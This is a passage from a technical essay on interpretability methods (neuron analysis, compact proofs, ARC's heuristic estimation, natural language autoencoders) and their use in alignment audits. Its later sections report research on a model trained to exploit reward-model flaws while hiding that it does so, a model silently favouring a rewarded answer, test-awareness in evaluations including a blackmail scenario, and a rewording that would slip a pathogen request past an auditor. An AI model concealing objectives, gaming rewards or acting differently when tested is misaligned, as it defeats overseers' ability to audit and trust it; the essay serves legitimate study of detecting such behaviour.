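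For language models, the essay offers a different explanation of neurons with several meanings, one Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron develops new uses from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final uses look unrelated only if you haven't seen the steps between them.

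Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one job or three is a matter of judgement, and people can see patterns too readily. In the BERT experiment described earlier, they found patterns in most random directions.

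A narrower claim may be easier to defend. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has far fewer dimensions and so needs more compression, and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A theoretical result by Adler and Shavit (2024), described by Shi and colleagues, supports treating the two places differently. It shows that for certain families of logical tasks, computing new features takes a wider layer than storing the results.

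Linsefors also points out that VPD found fewer live pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons but only 9,972 live pieces, even counting those in attention. If each neuron did several unrelated jobs, one might expect more pieces than neurons, but only if VPD separates the jobs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a toy network whose 64 circuits fit into only 8 rank-one pieces, because groups of eight circuits share the same neurons at one end. The penalty on frequently important pieces should encourage VPD to separate such circuits, but nobody knows how often it succeeds in a language model.

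### Testing neurons in a large model

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the router in each layer chooses experts that have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations among these neurons and setting the other 92.2 percent to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar traces into "modes", so a neuron that takes part in different computations has several modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered much more than the others. Grouping by computation avoids some of the problems of grouping texts by meaning, since a neuron may serve the same purpose in very different texts. They still found some neurons with unrelated roles.

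AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A language model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Predicting the activations token by token is harder. Replacing strong activations with predicted ones undid 73 percent of the damage from switching off the neuron, where 100 percent is the most that such a replacement could undo. Descriptions of the strong activations are therefore useful but incomplete.

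Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, studied neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from different layers directly, whereas separately trained dictionaries may use different latents for the same thing.

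The figures of 1 and 90 percent measure different things. Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts a neuron contributes on a single occasion, while Cammarata counted a neuron's jobs across texts. A neuron that does different jobs in different texts could pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time and still not have one main job by Cammarata's count.

Neurons can also work about as well as latents for tracing computations. Marks and colleagues had earlier needed far more neurons than dictionary nodes, in a comparison that favoured the dictionaries. But Arora and colleagues found that in a larger model, MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

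### More neurons per token in larger models

The 2.9 percent comes from one model. inneratom-ai took it as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within it. Larger models in each of four families need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
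| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The largest model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token, compared with the 320 expert neurons in the Goodfire test.

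Individual neurons could still be clear despite these numbers. A larger model may use more knowledge on each token, and each of the 286,000 neurons might have a good description. But no person could read that many descriptions to understand one prediction. The Dallas trace for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had only 257 neurons because it left out every neuron that contributed less than 0.5 percent of the score. Such a trace would miss a thousand neurons contributing 0.1 percent each, even though together they would add up to the whole score.

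In the Goodfire test, Tigges and colleagues also did not prune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the chosen experts. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12 percent. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8 percent figure suggests.

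Routing in a mixture-of-experts model can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only computer code to an expert, the strongest activations of each neuron in that expert will all come from code, whatever the neuron would do on other text. For two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting of the tokens.

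That result may not hold for the model in the Goodfire test, whose choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed. When the result was reported, inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on that model. Routing is also part of how a mixture-of-experts model works, so a description that holds only for the tokens an expert receives can be accurate in normal use, but it may fail if an unusual prompt sends the expert other tokens. More broadly, testingthewaters objects that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

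### Weak activations and neurons without labels

Keeping every neuron leaves no reconstruction error, but setting 92.2 percent of the expert activations to zero introduces a new error. If the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the 2.9 percent rise in loss is 0.058 nats. On the assumptions used earlier to convert loss into compute, a model with that higher loss could be trained with about a third of the original compute. The weak activations would therefore matter a lot together, even though most of them are individually unimportant.

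An average also doesn't show which predictions got worse. The same 0.058 nats could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from a rise of 5.8 nats on one token in a hundred. In the second case, pruning would leave most behaviour unchanged but ruin the model's performance on something rare.

The 2.9 percent is the effect of removing all the weak activations together, and some of them may cancel one another. It therefore doesn't show that every selection of them is safe to remove, as the strict rule from parameter decomposition requires, or that the strong activations alone give the network's real method. Removing random or adversarial selections would be a more informative test, though it would be hard to interpret for the same reasons as in VPD.

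Weak activations are also harder to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence on tokens where its activation is in its highest or lowest 3 percent, and that descriptions are most precise there. The label "Titanic" fits the strong activations of the neuron that Cammarata describes, but it would not lead a reader to expect the neuron's weaker activation when the text mentions a steam engine.

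Some neurons have no good label. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons and twice as many poles. If the estimate of 2 to 4 percent for Qwen3-32B also held for this model, about 18,000 to 37,000 poles would remain unexplained. Their share of the model's behaviour could be much smaller or much larger than their share of the count. Researchers could help settle this by removing these neurons and measuring how much the loss rises. They would also need a separate method for attention, which has no MLP neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that labelled neurons can already help auditors find hidden behaviours.

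Returning to neurons doesn't remove interference weights either, because neurons write to and read from the same crowded residual stream as latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative. Suppose 1,000 neurons are active with equal strength, and all are unrelated to a certain later neuron. Their small effects on its input partly cancel, typically leaving $\sqrt{1{,}000}/64 = 0.49$, about half what a single neuron would contribute if its output pointed exactly along the direction that the later neuron reads.

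## Proving a small model's accuracy when part of it is unexplained

Small effects from unrelated neurons usually largely cancel out, but nothing guarantees it. An average over test prompts shows only that they cancelled on those prompts. A proof of a model's accuracy has to allow for every combination that can't be ruled out, including the one in which all the small effects point the same way. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for a very small transformer and reports how much accuracy a partial explanation could still guarantee.

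### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task, max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives $64^4$, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer, and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which answered 99.92 percent of inputs correctly on average. They checked their approach on another 604 models with varying values of K.

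To solve the task, each model's attention head attends from the last position exponentially more to larger numbers, and copies whatever it attends to into the output scores. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. On the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the largest number therefore gets $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or about 53 percent, of the attention, and the model still outputs 40.

This explanation doesn't account for everything the model does. The attention scores consist mostly of one component, about 620 times as large as the next, but the others aren't zero. A number's position also slightly affects how much attention it gets, though removing this effect barely changed the average accuracy. The model copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, which matters only when all four numbers are that small (about one input in 7,000).

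### Shorter proofs, looser guarantees

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy. The second is the record of that calculation for one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. It requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If an input contains both a 20 and a 30 besides its largest and last numbers, their combined effect lies between the effects of two 20s and two 30s. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It is called the cubic proof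 because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

Still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They treat all numbers well below the largest as if each were the most harmful of them, or replace a matrix with its largest component and a bound on the rest. Gross and colleagues built 100 of these from three sets of options ($10 \times 5 \times 2$), which makes 102 strategies with the other two. The table shows a selection, averaged over the 151 models:

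| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cheaper bound on attention scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, crude bound on the direct path from the last number to the output | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The proof in the last row guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the differences in guaranteed accuracy come only from the proofs.

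Gross and colleagues also counted each proof's unexplained dimensions, the independent values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$, one output score for each of the 64 possible answers on every input. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$, and the shorter ones leave $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs therefore went with more understanding of the model, but their guarantees were still weaker.

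Some of the lost accuracy comes from treating related quantities separately. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The first term is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, and the second is between −1 and 1 in case A and between 9 and 11 in case B. The sum is never below 9. But a proof that uses the minimum of each term separately adds the 0 from case B to the −1 from case A, and guarantees only that the sum is at least −1. If we first move the second term's average for each case (0 or 10) into the first term, the first term is always 10, the remainder of the second is never below −1, and the guarantee is 9 again. Knowing which quantities varied together let the researchers make this rearrangement, which raised the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

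### Eight small errors

Researchers can't use such a rearrangement when they know nothing about how the errors combine. Suppose an explanation leaves eight errors in an output score, each of size $e$ and of unknown sign. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to $8e$. If the signs are random and independent, the products of different errors average to zero, so the expected square of the sum is $8e^2$, and the typical size of the sum is $\sqrt{8}\,e$, or about $2.8e$.

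If the correct answer leads by $5e$, a worst-case proof can't certify it, because the eight errors could add up to $8e$. If the errors' signs are random, the model is wrong only when at least seven of the eight errors point against the correct answer. This happens in 9 of the 256 possible combinations, so the model would be right on 96.5 percent of such inputs.

With 10,000 errors, the typical sum is only $100e$, but this figure depends heavily on independence. For $n$ errors in which every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical sum is

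$$e\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

With 10,000 errors and a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about $1{,}005e$, ten times the figure for independent errors. The conclusion depends on what one assumes about the errors, as in the dispute over which random vectors to compare with GPT-2's dictionary errors.

Gross and colleagues ran into the worst-case problem even in their tiny model, where the attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices. They simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the most harmful way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small from layer to layer.

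### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, doubts that worst-case proofs will ever be practical for large networks. It published *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* alongside the proofs to set out an alternative. A heuristic explanation is a best guess based on whatever structure someone has pointed out, assuming there is no other. Finding more structure can overturn the guess. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate until someone finds a pattern.

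ARC's Gabriel Wu applied this to max-of-K. His analysis roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did, but unlike those bounds, an estimate can be too high.

A heuristic estimate also differs from a sample average. Mike Winer of ARC gives the example of numbers below $2^{30}$, scored +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose we check 100 numbers and find 60 with +1 and 40 with −1. From the sample average, we would estimate the overall average as 0.2. If we instead presume that the scores are unrelated and average zero, we count each unchecked number as zero, and the estimate is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero.

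The same rule can give a badly wrong estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a function that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, although a simple analysis had suggested an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The heuristic estimate stays close to 0 until someone explains the pattern, even if the function always outputs 1. ARC accepts this because it wants to detect models that behave well whenever anyone tests them and badly elsewhere, and one shouldn't extrapolate from how such models behave in tests.

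### Counting surprise

ARC scores an explanation by adding two quantities in bits. The first is how surprising the explanation is, meaning how many things in it worked out by chance. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE now carries $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$ bits of surprise.

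| Structure pointed out | Cost of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half, so one of them is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates is halfway to this explanation. It takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. It becomes useful only with the next pattern, so a search that stopped whenever progress was small could easily miss the full explanation.

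A lookup table can also be an acceptable explanation by this standard if no other explanation has a lower total. This may be the case when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

### Estimates that beat sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more testable goal. Suppose $M$ is a network's output and $G$ the heuristic estimate of its average. In the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the estimate should satisfy

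$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(M),$$

where the right-hand side is the expected squared error of a sample average over that many inputs. The estimator may use an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so the full version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network.

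ARC hopes to use such estimates for failures too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would never reveal this, but we could estimate each condition's probability from a few million samples and multiply the three results. If one hidden cause produces all three conditions, the probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. The accuracy of the method therefore depends on how well it searches for such causes.

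By the end of 2025, ARC had methods for several problems with random components, such as finding the volume that remains when many random planes each cut away half of a space. Its 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* covers MLPs with several layers and random, untrained weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances, correlations and some higher-order statistics layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

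In theory, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$ for networks of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could with similar computation, with a relative error under 30 percent. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

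These gains are for random networks, where presuming a lack of structure should work best, because training creates the structure that makes a network useful. ARC has no comparable result for fully trained networks. It has made only partial progress on two-layer networks in which just the second layer is trained.

### Objections to ARC's plan

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raises two of the main objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The first is that some regularities have no explanation inside the network. "Obama" often follows "Barack" because of how people write, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it explains nothing about safety. The second objection is that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and nobody knows how to make sure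 that it includes any hidden deception, which may contribute nothing to the model's performance.

In 2026, ARC replied that it now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept only simple regularities in the data as brute facts. It wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that helps answer typical questions about the model, with extra computing time used to fill in unimportant details. This clarifies the line between what must be explained and what can be accepted, but makes the task more ambitious. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the weights. ARC accepts this because an algorithm would read it, so its approach gives up the usual last stage of describing the model in words.

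Cryptography gives another reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

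In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is about as easy as training the network. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

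### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a test that takes less work than a proof or a heuristic estimate. Researchers replace the activation of each part that is irrelevant according to the explanation with that part's activation on another, randomly chosen input. For relevant parts, they choose another input that is equivalent according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. For max-of-K, one could compute the attention scores as if the last number were different, since the explanation implies that this change hardly matters.

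Resampling gives each part a realistic value, whereas a proof would assume the most harmful one. If the eight errors took their values from eight different inputs, they would typically add up to $2.8e$, even if they always had the same sign as each other in the intact model. Resampling can also overstate the error. Suppose one part always adds 5 or −5 and another always cancels it. Taking both values from the same input preserves the cancellation, while taking them from different inputs produces an error of 10 half the time. The result therefore depends on which correlations between parts are preserved, and the explanation may not specify this.

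An explanation can also pass by calling every detail relevant, because then nothing changes. A related weakness affects tests that match the steps of a proposed algorithm to a network's activations and then intervene on them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports on networks trained to use one of two logical procedures. With a linear match at the second layer, the right procedure scored 1 and the other scored about 0.65 to 0.75. With a flexible nonlinear match, both scored almost perfectly. Such tests are informative only if researchers limit how complicated the match can be.

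### Paying for the explanation and the remainder

Description length avoids the first problem by counting the size of the explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write the total as

$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. Surprise accounting divides the total in much the same way.

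The Gemma 2 dictionaries show how this could work in practice. Naming 60 active latents takes about 568 bits per token with 16,384 latents to choose from, and about 928 with 1,048,576. The wider dictionary lowers the FVU from 0.311 to 0.219. If the error behaved like Gaussian noise spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, encoding it to a fixed precision would take

$$\frac{3{,}584}{2}\,\log_2\frac{0.311}{0.219} \approx 907$$

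fewer bits per token. The net saving is about 550 bits. But the wider dictionary also contains 3.7 billion more numbers, or 59 billion bits at 16 bits each, so it would pay for itself only after about 110 million tokens. A dictionary with one latent per data point would never pay for itself on realistic data.

Adding the bits needed to describe the explanation to the bits needed to describe the remainder gives both equal weight, even if the remainder contains the behaviour someone is worried about. Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the simplest explanation whose error stays below a chosen limit. They apply the limit to each part of the model as well as to its final output. Someone has to decide how to measure the error and how much to tolerate.

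### Limits on complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model that performs well on a complex task can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Up to small terms, they show that

$$\text{length of explanation} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,C(Y \mid X) - \mathbb{E}[\text{log perplexity}].$$

Here $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer $Y$ from the question $X$, and the log perplexity is the number of bits needed to encode the answer using the model's predictions. A completely faithful explanation lets us compute those predictions. Together, the explanation and the encoded answer form a program that produces $Y$ from $X$, so this program can't be shorter than $C(Y \mid X)$. If $C(Y \mid X)$ is 1,000 bits and the encoded answer takes 100, the explanation must be at least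 about 900 bits long.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. For a single answer, the bound is never much higher than the length of that answer, which may be a page of text, because a program can always print the answer directly. Applying the argument to a large batch of answers would give a stronger bound. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) summarises a similar result from 2025, that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Neither result rules out ARC's very long explanations, or short ones that fail only on inputs where errors don't matter.

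Finding a good explanation can be hard even when one exists. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that searching for the smallest circuit that produces a behaviour is computationally intractable. Removing parts one at a time isn't a reliable shortcut. Hadad, Katz and Bassan illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) with a small logical circuit. Its three parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and it outputs TRUE if an odd number of them are TRUE. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the first part alone is enough. But removing any single part makes the output wrong, so a search that tries one removal at a time would keep all three.

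Hadad and colleagues also used verification software to find circuits in image models whose outputs provably stay close to the full model's throughout a continuous range of inputs. Circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs could fail after extremely small changes to those inputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed worst-case guarantees for the dictionaries and transcoders of real language models. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, typically only about half of the 20 most active latents in GPT-2's dictionaries stayed in the top 20, though Gemma 2 2B's did considerably better. They then bounded the error, one layer at a time, over all the synonyms for a sentence's words at once. Training a GPT-2 dictionary to keep this error small reduced the bound by about 90 percent, but even then only 2 or 3 of the top 20 latents were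 guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements. The guarantee also covers every vector between the activations for different synonyms. Real sentences don't produce most of these vectors, so the worst case over real sentences could be much milder. In one of the paper's examples, though, an ordinary rewording changed the most active latents from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on those labels would have let the request through.

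## Auditing a model with incomplete tools

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually before its release. Their tools leave much of the model unexplained. This matters most when they find nothing, because the unexplained part could still produce such behaviour. If they do find something, they can confirm it in other ways.

### A hidden objective

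Researchers test how well audits work by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. Four human teams, some using sparse autoencoders, investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and hid that it did so.

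*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. Training began with synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them without revealing why. An auditor therefore has to find both the unusual behaviors and their shared cause.

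Before 2026, success at this task depended heavily on access to the training data. In an experiment by Bricken and colleagues, cited by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents audited a model using a dictionary. They could succeed if the dictionary's training text included the synthetic documents, and failed if it didn't. This agrees with the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. It also suggests that the dictionary may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

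### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

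$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, they degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the NLA explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 percent (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4). The researchers scale every activation to length 1 so that a few enormous ones can't dominate the score as they did in Qwen. As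 a result, the description doesn't have to convey the activation's length.

Unlike a dictionary's reconstruction score, an NLA's score also reflects what is lost in putting activations into words. The two models could still score well by using a hidden code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

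The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing every token also becomes impractical in transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

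In another case, the user asked Opus to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive.

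The most important use was to detect whether the model recognises tests, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

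Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its belief. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised it, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The measure therefore responds in the right way, but its absolute level means little. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did. A sample of 50 tokens has a $0.99^{50}$, or 61 percent, chance of missing a passage that makes up 1 percent of a response. Sampling can't fully explain the gap, though, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test.

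### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the text, and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

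The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, although the reconstruction kept improving. A false claim may still help the reconstructor get close to the activation, for example by naming the wrong king of the right dynasty. Deleting false but related claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims did the most harm, but the differences are too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

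These checks work only for statements about the text, so a statement about what the model is thinking needs a different test. In one experiment, a system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, though the model's behaviour was fragile and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through the public version of Opus.

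### The hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the hidden-objective audit with AI agents. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer of the target model, on general text without the synthetic documents. Agents with the NLA could now identify the cause without seeing any of the model's training data. The technology site Noqta reports that they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for the baselines. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that these habits exploit known flaws in reward models.

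The NLA has an advantage in this comparison because its verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so its own weights hold what that model learned from the documents. Its mention of the Oxford study could therefore come from those weights instead of the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what the activation represented when the model added the chocolate.

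Success also depended on the choice of layer. The successful NLA was just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant latent. Another NLA, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned specific habits but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

Sometimes a simple search worked better than either tool. Agents that could search only the pretraining text found the synthetic documents in it almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

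### Where ordinary probes do better

Researchers have also tested whether dictionaries help them detect something they can already name. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Probes on a dictionary's latents did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations. The latents should have had an advantage, because if one of them represents harmful intent, a probe that relies on it should ignore accidental patterns in the training prompts, such as their length or style. The team published the result as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

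The relevant information may have been in the error vector or spread over too many latents. A probe trained on the error vectors alone would help distinguish these two cases.

Kantamneni and colleagues report a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* On average, ordinary probes did better than probes on latents, even when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Probes on latents did better on some datasets, so they would be a useful addition if one could tell in advance when to use them. But combining both kinds of probe brought no consistent gain over combining several ordinary methods.

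### Searching for what nobody has named

Supporters of dictionaries reply that detection is the wrong test, because a dictionary or an NLA might reveal a concept that nobody thought to ask about. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. With the Russian replies, for example, an investigator is unlikely to have trained a probe for "the user is secretly a native speaker of Russian". An unprompted description is also stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question, because a model might guess the answer.

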